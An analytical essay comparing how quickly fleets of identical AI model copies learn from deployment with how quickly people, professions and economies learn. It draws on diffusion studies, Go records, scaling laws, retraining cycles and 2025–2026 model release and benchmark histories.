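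People often say that medical evidence takes 17 years to reach practice. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, traced this claim to a 2000 article by Balas and Boren. Of 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited it, 77 referred to the 17-year gap. The first half of Balas and Boren's article averages several earlier studies, which defined putting evidence into practice in different ways. In the second half, they calculated that across nine clinical areas, use of a landmark study's findings rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year after the study appeared, so it would take 15.6 years to reach 50%. They attributed 6.3 of those years to getting the findings into reviews, papers and textbooks, and the other 9.3 to getting clinicians to act on them.

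The result depends heavily on the choice of 50%. At the same pace, use would reach 25% after about eight years and 80% after 25 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) had already met this problem in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. They found 23 papers that measured delays in health research but could compare few of them, because the papers measured different things between different points in time. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for a new test in *Does It Really Take 17 Years*. They will look at the trials behind clinical recommendations.

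Some of the delay is also deliberate. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of how surgical trials affected practice in England, found that individuals, official committees and professional societies weighed each new trial against everything else they knew, and often had plausible reasons for not following it. Thomson and colleagues cite the use of ivermectin, an unproven treatment for COVID-19, as an example of the danger of moving too fast. A profession is therefore slow partly because the people who would have to act on a lesson check it a second time, which copies of a model don't do before they receive new weights.

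Whole economies take longer still. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) studied 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, but the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The sample may exaggerate this fall, because technologies invented after 2000 have not existed long enough to show a lag of 40 years.

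Adoption is also a poor measure of how much people use a technology. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use new technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and Mestieri (2018) report in *If Technology Has Arrived* that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. The foreword to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN agency WIPO, contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread around the world, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month. However, trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm around one.

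The two to seven months that an event took to reach the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 look very short beside these figures. But the medical lag ends when half of clinical practice has changed, while the fleet's lag ends when the developer releases the new version. Some customers will keep using the old version, and others will need time to find out what the new one can do. A fleet is still quick compared with a whole profession, but slow compared with a doctor who reads the landmark study on the day it appears and acts on it the next morning.

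### Do more minds learn faster?

Joseph Henrich's collective brain hypothesis, which Patel borrowed for his firms of AIs, is that invention in human societies depends less on individual genius than on how many minds a society has and how well ideas pass between them. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, models a related mechanism mathematically. In the model, individuals learn partly by themselves and partly from others who know more. A larger, better connected group gives each learner more people to learn from, and so a better chance of finding someone with unusually useful knowledge. If learners copy accurately enough, knowledge can build up over generations until the group has tools that no member could have invented alone. The model is meant to explain how human brains evolved to be larger, so it offers a reason why larger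 groups might be more inventive but doesn't measure how much size helps modern societies.

Beheim's review shows that the evidence from real populations is mixed. Larger populations in Oceania had more complex toolkits, and larger cities have higher rates of invention. He writes that, as a basic pattern, cultural complexity rises with the logarithm of population, which would mean that growth from a thousand people to a million adds only as much complexity as growth from one person to a thousand. But music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and economists find that research has not sped up in proportion to the number of scientists.

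#### A ceiling on innovation

André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, offer one explanation for such diminishing returns. In their first model, people divide a fixed amount of development time between growing their bodies, learning what others already know, and discovering something new. Since learning a fact takes less time than discovering it, everyone catches up with existing knowledge first. Each person then works on a problem that nobody else is working on. But each also has to learn what all the others discover, which leaves less time for their own discoveries. André and Baumard call this "cultural interference".

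A simplified version that leaves out bodily growth makes the limit easy to see. Suppose that in a year of effort one person can discover η units of knowledge, or learn λ units that somebody else has discovered. If *N* people together discover *r* units a year, each of them discovers *r/N* and has to learn the rest. Both tasks must fit into one year:

(r/N) / η + (r − r/N) / λ = 1

which gives

r = Nηλ / (λ + (N − 1)η)

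André and Baumard illustrate their model with λ = 5 and η = 0.1. With these values, one person discovers 0.1 units a year, 100 people discover 3.4, and 1,000 people discover 4.8. A million people barely reach 5, because nobody can learn more than 5 units a year.

In the full model, the total stock of knowledge also reaches a ceiling, which is the same for any population. André and Baumard compare this to a story by Dino Buzzati in which workers keep building the Eiffel Tower higher, until climbing up and down takes the whole working day. Their second model lets knowledge make people more productive, as if the workers had also built a lift. Knowledge then accumulates faster and faster at first, but it still levels off in the basic version. Division of labour can raise the limit, because people benefit from engines without learning how they work. The first model's strict ceiling therefore depends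 on assuming that everybody has to learn everything, which is less realistic for a modern economy than for a small band of foragers.

#### Four centuries of Go

Beheim's Go records cover a real community as it grew from a few hundred known players to thousands. He analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, leaving out every game that involved a superhuman AI program, and classified them by their first two moves. Players had used 256 different openings, but the eight most common made up 90% of the games. To allow for this unevenness, he calculated the effective number of openings:

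D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening *i*. If players used ten openings equally often, *D* would be 10, and if nearly everyone used the same one, it would be close to 1. For the whole database it is about 11.

As the number of players grew, diversity rose until the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and then fell. The largest populations had the lowest diversity on record. Over the same decades, the network of players changed from many small groups to a few large ones. Beheim connects the two trends. Good ideas can't spread between groups that have no contact, but if everyone is in close contact, the whole community may settle on a few favourites before anyone has developed the alternatives. A partly divided community avoids both problems.

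This doesn't show that large communities learn more slowly, because diversity is not the same as skill. Go players have become noticeably stronger since 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol and players began learning from AI programs. Yet their openings are less varied than those of the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the lost openings may have been bad, since programs that learned Go without human games arrived at openings much like those that people had already come to prefer. The rules, the internet and the number of players changed together, so we can't tell from these records how much population alone contributed.

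### What carries over to identical copies

André and Baumard's ceiling on the gains from population size does not apply directly to a fleet. The ceiling exists because each person must spend time learning what others have found, whereas one training run does this for every copy of a model. More records make the run longer, but the copies lose no working time to it. A fleet of a million could therefore keep gaining from its size well beyond the point where a human population would stop.

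However, the people in the model are good at dividing up the work, and identical copies may not be. If a thousand copies face the same problem, many are likely to try the same few approaches, and the fleet would learn little more from a thousand similar failures than from one. Muthukrishna and colleagues' mechanism also depends on individuals knowing different things. Copies differ only through the users and tasks they meet, so the variety of a fleet's work should matter more than the number of copies. A developer could add variety by giving copies different instructions, or by training several versions separately and comparing them.

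Variety also protects ideas that most people have given up. The Go opening Q16, D4 disappeared during Japan's Edo period, which ended in 1868, and returned in the late twentieth century with new continuations. Among humans, a few stubborn players or an old book can keep such an idea available. If retraining weakens a skill in a fleet, an older checkpoint may be the only version that still has it.

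Yet identical learners can do extremely well in the right conditions. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts match results from the difference in players' ratings, while no human player has passed 3,900. In effect, copies of one network overtook a community that had been improving for centuries. But every game of Go has a definite result and AlphaGo Zero could start another immediately, whereas a fleet that handles lawsuits cannot practise this way.

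## A calculation of fleet experience against human experience

Whether a fleet's size makes it a faster learner than people depends on how much experience the copies gather, how much of that experience the developer can use, and how much more experience a model needs than a person to learn the same thing. Companies publish some of these figures, and the rest can be roughly estimated.

### How much a fleet takes in

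Google publishes some of the largest totals. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that the company's services were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, about seven times as many as a year earlier. That is more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 77 trillion words if a token is about three-quarters of an English word.

Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours this makes 32,000 words a day, or about 260 trillion for the world's 8.2 billion people. People speak fewer words than they take in, because one speaker can have many listeners and some of the words come from print. If we assume that the average person speaks 15,000 words a day, humanity speaks about 120 trillion a day.

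By this count, Google's services process as many words as 2.4 billion people hear and read, which is more people than live in any single country. That is a little over 60% of all the words people say aloud. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, grew from 19 billion tokens a minute in May to nearly 32 billion in October. If the rest of Google's services grew at the same rate, together they now process about as many words as people say aloud.

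Tokens are a poor unit for experience, though. The Decoder, a technology news site, argued that an earlier Google total mostly reflected computing effort, and that token consumption was growing faster than actual use. For example, suppose an AI agent takes 100 steps to finish a task, each step adds 1,000 tokens to its context, and the service counts the whole context again at every step. The count comes to about 5 million tokens, but the record of the task is only 100,000 tokens long. Greater use also explains some of the growth. Pichai says that daily requests to the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold in the year to May.

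Users themselves write much less. Panto, which compiles statistics on ChatGPT, cites an OpenAI paper's count of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 per user. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives OpenAI's latest disclosed figure as more than 2.5 billion a day, which is nearly the same rate. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If they write as often as users did in 2025, they send about 4.4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 50 words per message, that is 220 billion words, or about as many as 15 million people say in a day.

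| Daily quantity | Approximate words | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that all Google services process (May 2026) | 77 trillion | What 2.4 billion people hear and read |
| Tokens that pass through Google's API (October 2026) | 35 trillion | What 1.1 billion people hear and read |
| Messages that users send to ChatGPT (estimate for December 2026) | 220 billion | What 15 million people say |

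Measured in tokens, a fleet therefore gathers more experience than the population of any country, but not more than the whole world. The messages it receives amount to less than larger countries produce, since ChatGPT receives about as many words as the people of one fairly small country exchange with each other.

Google's totals also combine many models, whereas a fleet consists of copies of one. Rijo reports that free Gemini accounts lost two of their three models in October, keeping only Flash-Lite, and that consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the app's billion monthly users may therefore never use its strongest model. Experience is also divided among rival companies. Rijo cites figures from the research firm Comscore in which ChatGPT received 50% of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026 and Gemini received 30%.

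### How much of it a developer may train on

A developer can't train on everything its fleet handles. Anthropic's distinction between personal and business users is common. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, and didn't train on paying business customers' data by default.

The effect of leaving businesses out depends on whether use is measured in users or tokens. DoNews reports that in February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, including over 9 million paying business users. Leaving out that group would exclude only about 1% of ChatGPT's users. Business use looks far larger when measured in tokens. Google's API handled about a quarter of the company's tokens in May, and much of that traffic comes from firms that have built its models into their own products. These firms probably also supply a disproportionate share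 of the records that matter most for learning a job, because their copies do accounts, contracts and customer service all day, while many consumers ask for things like recipes.

A company can learn from its own staff's use of AI without customers' permission. According to Pichai, Google's internal developer tools were processing half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion by May. He says this scale created "a powerful feedback loop" that helped the company improve Gemini 3.5. Three trillion is only about 3% of Google's daily total, but it is largely software work, where tests show whether the code runs and Google can see what happened to the code afterward.

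Even when a developer has permission to train on its fleet's records, many of them don't show whether the work succeeded. A user who closes the window may have got what they wanted or given up. Suppose a developer may train on 40% of its fleet's work, and a quarter of those records show the outcome clearly enough, so it can use 10% of the total. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, which also depends on whether users' reactions are useful for training. Researchers have tested this in experiments.

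The supply of these records has grown faster than the ability to learn from them. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) describes a talk by Ronak Malde, founder of the start-up Trajectory, who estimates, without giving a source, that AI models process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day in use. He mainly argues that developers leave the lessons in these interactions unused while spending more and more on artificial tasks. Some of these tasks, he says, take a model days to complete and may not resemble what users need.

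### When pooled experience beats one worker's

The following model is an illustration, with round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It compares a fleet with one person who works full time at a skill, and uses four quantities:

- *N* is the number of copies at work, counted as full-time workers.
- *u* is the fraction of their work that the developer can use for training.
- *s* is the fraction of that usable work that bears on the skill.
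- *k* is how many times as much experience a model needs as a person to learn the same thing.

Over a period *T*, the person gathers *T* of experience. The fleet gathers *N·T*, of which the developer can use *N·u·T*, and *N·u·s·T* concerns the skill. Dividing by *k* converts this into the amount of human experience that would teach as much. The fleet is ahead if

N·u·s·T / k > T

and since *T* appears on both sides, this becomes

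N·u·s > k

This calculation assumes *N* = 10 million and *u* = 0.1. That value of *N* is about the right order of magnitude for a service like ChatGPT. If each of its 4.4 billion daily messages replaced one minute of a person's work, the total would equal about 9 million people working eight hours a day. The fleet then has a million copies' worth of usable experience, and the result depends on how much of that experience concerns the skill. The table also compares the fleet with an office of 100 people who share everything they learn, which multiplies the right-hand side by 100.

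| How many times as much experience a model needs (*k*) | Relevant share needed to outpace one worker | Relevant share needed to outpace an office of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 0.001% | Above 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.1% | Above 10% |
| 100,000 | Above 10% | Impossible |
| 1,000,000 | Breaks even at 100% | Impossible |

At *k* = 1,000, the fleet learns faster than a single bookkeeper if more than one copy in a thousand is doing bookkeeping, which is quite plausible. At *k* = 1,000,000, every copy would have to do nothing but bookkeeping for the fleet just to match a single bookkeeper.

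The inequality also expresses the skeptics' point about local knowledge numerically. Only one copy in the fleet works for the firm whose accountant wants refunds deducted from purchases, so *N·s* for that firm's own habits equals one, however large the fleet is. The fleet therefore beats a new employee at learning those habits only if *k* is below one, meaning that the model learns from less experience than a person.

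Training a separate model for a single business can raise *u* and *s*, but it lowers *N*. Trajectory sells tools for this, and Malde names the legal AI company Harvey among its early customers. Suppose such a company runs 10,000 copies and can use all their records, and half of the copies' work involves the skill in question. The company then has 5,000 copies' worth of relevant experience, which is plenty at *k* = 1,000 but far too little at *k* = 100,000.

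Identical copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the formula overstates the left-hand side. The comparison also leaves out the help that real workers get from colleagues and books.

### How much more experience a model needs

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on *k*, the least certain of the four numbers. Patel estimates that it is somewhere between thousands and millions, based on a few rough comparisons.

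The best known of these comparisons concerns language. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in around 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while developers train the most capable models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

However, this ratio doesn't measure *k* for any particular skill. Those trillions of tokens teach a model dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, which is more than anyone learns by the age of 18. A fair comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to reach an 18-year-old's command of one language. A fleet also begins with everything its first training taught it, so the relevant quantity is the *additional* experience it needs to learn the next skill.

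Patel's other examples come closer to this. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's 16 years of experience with moving objects count as training too, he writes, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so counting only the 20 hours of driving would make the ratio more than 4,000 times larger. The ratio depends heavily on how much of the teenager's earlier learning counts as training, and there is no agreed rule for this.

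He also notes that to teach a model one office skill, companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples, marking schemes and explanations. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. This is evidence that even an already educated model learns slowly, but it doesn't measure *k* either, since a company may pay for extra examples to make the result reliable.

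At the other extreme, EfficientZero suggests that *k* may be below one for Atari games if only real play counts. A developer can rarely simulate an office as easily as an Atari game, so *k* is probably well above one for most jobs.

#### Evolution and the senses

One common objection is that such comparisons are unfair to the models because people start life with the benefit of billions of years of evolution, so their "training data" should include everything their ancestors went through. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the results of that much training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome is only about 0.75 gigabytes.) He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the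 brain still acquires its detailed knowledge within one lifetime.

He adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill. Someone who has been to school doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but a model already trained on most of the internet still needs hundreds of experts.

Whether a fleet learns faster than a worker doesn't depend on who is right about evolution. Even if people learn quickly because of what their ancestors went through, the fleet still has to gather the extra experience. The objection is relevant to how hard it would be to build a better learner. If evolution mainly found a good learning method, researchers might find one too, without repeating the whole of evolution.

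The other objection is that people learn from far more than words. Patel accepts that including sights, sounds and other sensations would bring a person's total from birth to adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If models train on 10 to 100 trillion tokens and a person takes in 10 to 100 billion, the ratio falls to between 100 and 10,000. At a ratio of 100, the fleet in the table would need only one relevant copy in 10,000.

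Patel doubts that this material explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still become fully capable adults. But a blind person still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf person still sees. The argument shows that people can do without any one of these streams, but not that they could do without all of them, which is nearer to the position of a model trained on text.

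#### Can developers bring the number down?

The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Since larger models learn more from the same data, it would be natural to hope that a model the size of a brain might learn as efficiently as one. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, to argue that it would not. The law predicts a model's average error at guessing the next token:

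error = E + A / P^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and *B* are constants. Too few weights and too little data each add a separate amount of error.

Suppose a developer has split its computing power between weights and data to minimize error. The weights' term is then 0.28/0.34, or 82%, as large as the data's term. An infinitely large model would remove the weights' term, so the data's term could grow by 82% before the error returned to where it started. The developer could then use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds the factor to ten. A thousandfold gap would still be more than a hundredfold, so model size alone can't close it.

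A better training method might do more. Reinforcement learning often gives a whole attempt a single score, which Malde compares to marking a pupil's essay 87 out of 100 with no comments. His alternative is on-policy self-distillation, using a short hint instead of the week of context Patel envisions. A copy of the model is given the hint and judges each token of an attempt made without it, so the model should need fewer attempts.

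So far the method works best on short tasks. Malde reports that with a model of around 120 billion weights, training became unstable on tasks in which the model used tools 50 to 100 times. The copy with the hint kept pulling the other one back to a different route, and the model learned to fill its reasoning with words like "wait" and "but". When the hint included the answer to a sum, the model also learned to reason backwards from an answer that it wouldn't have in real use. In response, Trajectory gave less weight to steps where the two copies disagreed strongly and removed the answers from the hints. Malde says that its model then did better on long office tasks than one trained by reinforcement learning, but he gives no scores, so we can't tell how far *k* fell.

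A high *k* may also be affordable. Patel notes that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would never be worth training, but a developer pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Low sample efficiency is then mainly a problem where there isn't enough experience to learn from, as with one firm's accounts.

### Diminishing returns

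In the inequality, the ten-millionth copy counts as much as the first. The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how wrong this is. With an exponent of 0.28, ten times the data leaves 10^−0.28, or 52%, of the error caused by limited data. Halving that error takes about 12 times the data, and doubling the data removes only 18% of it.

Suppose a fleet of one copy would have 100 units of this error after a year. Ten copies would have about 52, so the first tenfold increase removes about 48 units. A million copies would have 2.1 and ten million would have 1.1, so the last nine million copies remove only about one unit. Patel's expectation that the first thousand AI consultants would teach their fleet much more than later ones fits this pattern. But the curve never flattens completely, and the last unit could consist of rare and expensive mistakes.

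The same exponent can be used to estimate how much a lead in experience reduces errors. Suppose the fleet's *N·u·s* is ten times *k*, so it gathers the equivalent of ten years of human experience every year. If people's errors fell along the same curve, the fleet would still make about half of one worker's avoidable errors, not a tenth. With a twofold lead, it would still make 82% of them. Small changes in *N* or *u* therefore matter little, but a thousandfold uncertainty in *k* can determine whether the fleet or the worker learns faster.

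These figures may be off because the law describes how well models predict text when developers train them from scratch, and mistakes at work may fall faster or slower than the law implies. Identical copies also produce records that are more alike than web pages by different people, so a fleet's returns may diminish sooner. Patel suspects that humans are on a different curve altogether, in which case no single value of *k* would hold at every level of skill.

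### What the length of the cycle changes

The period *T* cancels out of the inequality, so retraining more often doesn't by itself turn a slow learner into a fast one. A fleet whose experience is worth half of one worker's will fall further behind that worker every month, whether its developer retrains it every quarter or every five hours, and a fleet whose experience is worth ten workers' will pull ahead on either schedule.

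What the cycle does set is the lag. With quarterly collection and one month for training and release, the average wait is two and a half months and the longest is four. The fleet will therefore need some time to overtake a worker who starts on the same day and learns from each day's work at once. If *R* is the fleet's rate of learning compared with the worker's, so that *R* = *N·u·s / k*, and *L* is the longest lag, the fleet is sure to stay ahead from the time

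t = L·R / (R − 1)

With a lag of four months, a fleet that learns ten times as fast as the worker is permanently ahead after about four and a half months. One that learns twice as fast needs eight months, and one that is only 10% faster needs 44. In a job where the rules change every year, the slowest of these fleets would never pull ahead.

The length of the retraining cycle also limits how many rounds of learning a fleet can complete in sequence. A fleet gets four rounds a year with quarterly retraining, and about 1,750 if its developer retrains every five hours, as the maker of at least one product does. The number of rounds matters when each lesson depends on the one before. An agent that can't log in to a supplier's website never reaches the order form, so it produces no records of the mistakes it would make there. Until it masters the form, it won't find out what goes wrong with deliveries.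 Ten such stages would take two and a half years with quarterly releases but only 50 hours with five-hour cycles, if every cycle supplied enough examples.

That condition is often hard to meet. A quarter contains about 440 five-hour cycles, so each cycle receives about one 440th of the quarter's data. If a fleet meets a certain error 1,000 times a quarter and needs 500 examples to correct it, each cycle brings in only two or three, and the developer has to wait about 45 days to collect them all. Retraining every five hours would then correct the error sooner than retraining at the end of the quarter, but would save much less time than the difference between the two schedules suggests. Short cycles help most with common errors, which supply hundreds of examples within hours. With rare errors, the speed of correction depends on the size of the fleet.

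There are also practical limits on how short a cycle can be. When someone in Malde's audience asked whether his models could learn in real time, he called the present stage "pseudo-continual learning". Data comes in constantly, but Trajectory still trains in separate batches and then uploads the changed model. If thousands of tasks are running at once, some will finish after the model has changed, and their records will describe the behaviour of an older version.

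### Retraining when AI does the research

Serial rounds matter even more in the software intelligence explosion that Forethought expects, because each generation of models would help build the next. If each one takes months to train, the wait might seem to prevent the explosion.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that it would not. It assumes that AI has fully automated AI research and that progress would accelerate if new models needed no retraining. With retraining included, progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is larger if progress would otherwise have been extremely fast, because a three-month wait matters much more in a process that takes six months than in one that takes ten years.

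How much training slows progress depends on whether training itself gets faster. Suppose, hypothetically, that research takes six months for the first generation and half as long for each one after that. Without any training time, ten generations take about 12 months. If each also needs three months of training, they take about 42 months, and new generations can never arrive less than three months apart, though each could bring a larger improvement than the last. But better software can also make training more efficient. If training time also halves with each generation, starting from three months, all ten take about 18 months. These numbers are not Forethought's, and they give a longer delay than its 20%.

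Forethought also gives a rough lower limit on how long the whole explosion would take. It assumes that training a leading model takes three months today, and that the first AI to fully automate AI research will take as long to train. Under these assumptions, its simple models imply that the explosion is unlikely to be complete within ten months. "Complete" here means the point at which the equations send AI capabilities towards infinity, though Forethought points out that real systems would reach some other limit sooner.

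Forethought gives two reasons why progress could be faster than this estimate. First, the calculation leaves out improvements that don't require training from scratch, such as running the same model more cheaply or training an existing one further. If these are large, progress could be very fast without any new model. Second, training runs may have become shorter by the time AI can do all the research. If they last a month or less, Forethought considers completion within ten months much more plausible.

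Developers are already trying to shorten retraining cycles. Google can now spread a training run across several sites and more than a million of its own chips, and Pichai says this will let developers train larger and more capable models "in weeks rather than months".

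## Version histories: what frontier models gain from one release to the next

Release dates show how often users get new weights, and test scores give some idea of how much each version improves on the last. The table lists the leading general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025 and 2026, excluding smaller models and those made only for coding.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
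|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3 (16 Apr) | Claude Opus 4 (May) | – |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | – |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
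| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | – |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (2 Sep) | Fable 5.1 (1 Sep) | – |
| Oct–early Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct) |

Most of the exact dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's log of changes to its Gemini API. AI News Today dates GPT-4.5 and o3, and ScriptByAI's *Timeline of ChatGPT* dates GPT-5.5. The dates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of models and their test scores.

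### How often new versions arrive

OpenAI released a new leading model every 10.6 weeks on average up to GPT-5.4, and every 9.2 weeks since. Anthropic's average fell from about ten weeks, up to Opus 4.6, to about eight. But Anthropic's drop depends on counting Fable 5 as a separate release. Fable 5 came out only 12 days after Opus 4.8 and belongs to a more expensive class of model, so it is hardly a successor. If the two count as one release, Anthropic's recent average is ten weeks, about the same as before.

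The gaps between Google's releases show no trend. Gemini 3 Pro came 34 weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro came 13 weeks later, and Gemini 4 Argon came another 34 weeks after that, although ARC Prize lists two more Gemini 4 models in November.

Releases have sped up much more for smaller models. Google's cheaper Flash models used to come out four to six months apart, but versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 came out about three weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Anthropic launched seven models of all sizes in the nine months from August 2025 to April 2026, and nine in the next six and a half months. Many people use only the smaller models, so the fleets they use now change more often than the table suggests.

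A developer can prepare several models at once, so an experience may take longer than ten weeks to reach the weights even when releases are ten weeks apart. Some releases are also suspended or withdrawn. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it and restored access on 1 July. A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini within a week because its monitoring had flagged more problem content.

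### How much better each version is

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many disciplines, it rose from 65.6% to 74.2%.

It is hard to compare gains in points, because a model that already scores 90% has only ten points left to gain. An alternative is to ask how much of the remaining gap the new version closed:

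share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

By this measure Fable 5.2 closed 29% of the gap on the Remote Labor Index and 25% on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic gives percentage scores for both versions of Fable on eleven tests, and the share of the gap closed on them ranges from 12% to 52%, with a median of 31%. A developer that closed 31% of the remaining gap five times in a year would close 84% of the original gap.

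Projecting such a figure forward would be rash, though, as OpenAI's results show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model of that name with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, closing more than half of the gap to a perfect score. On LifeSciBench, which covers the life sciences, it rose from 59.9% to 60.3%, closing 1% of the gap. An index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, rose from 60.9 to 61.2. How much the models appear to have improved in those eight weeks therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

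Companies also choose which scores to put on a launch page. A test that an outside organisation ran on successive versions would be a better record of progress.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to near-perfect

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes such a test, made up of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, and must work out without instructions what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers used no words or numbers and avoided anything close to an existing game, so that players would have to learn each game from scratch. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so trying everything until something works is penalised.

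In March 2026 humans could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while the best AI models scored below 1%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%, not 100%.

The foundation now tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, the software also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when a session gets long.

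| Model | Release in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Opus 4.8 score comes from Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The standard-setup scores for the two November models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

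OpenAI's models gained 7 points from one release to the next, then 55, then 8. The average gain of 23 points per release is far from any of the three.

Accounts of how the models played suggest what changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure in the spring was that a model noticed what a key did, such as rotating an object, but misunderstood the game as a whole. By July, Opus 5 was translating the games into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra made up a shorthand for each game, and one of its plans, shown in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is a single line listing which coloured parts to extend, retract and shorten, in order.

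#### The same result on each reading

A skeptic would point out that a person works out most of these games within a few minutes. The models took more than five months and several releases to get there on the adapted setup, and after nearly eight months they still fell short of a full score on the standard one. A copy that solves a game still has to work it out again the next day unless somebody saved its notes, while a person would remember at least the main idea.

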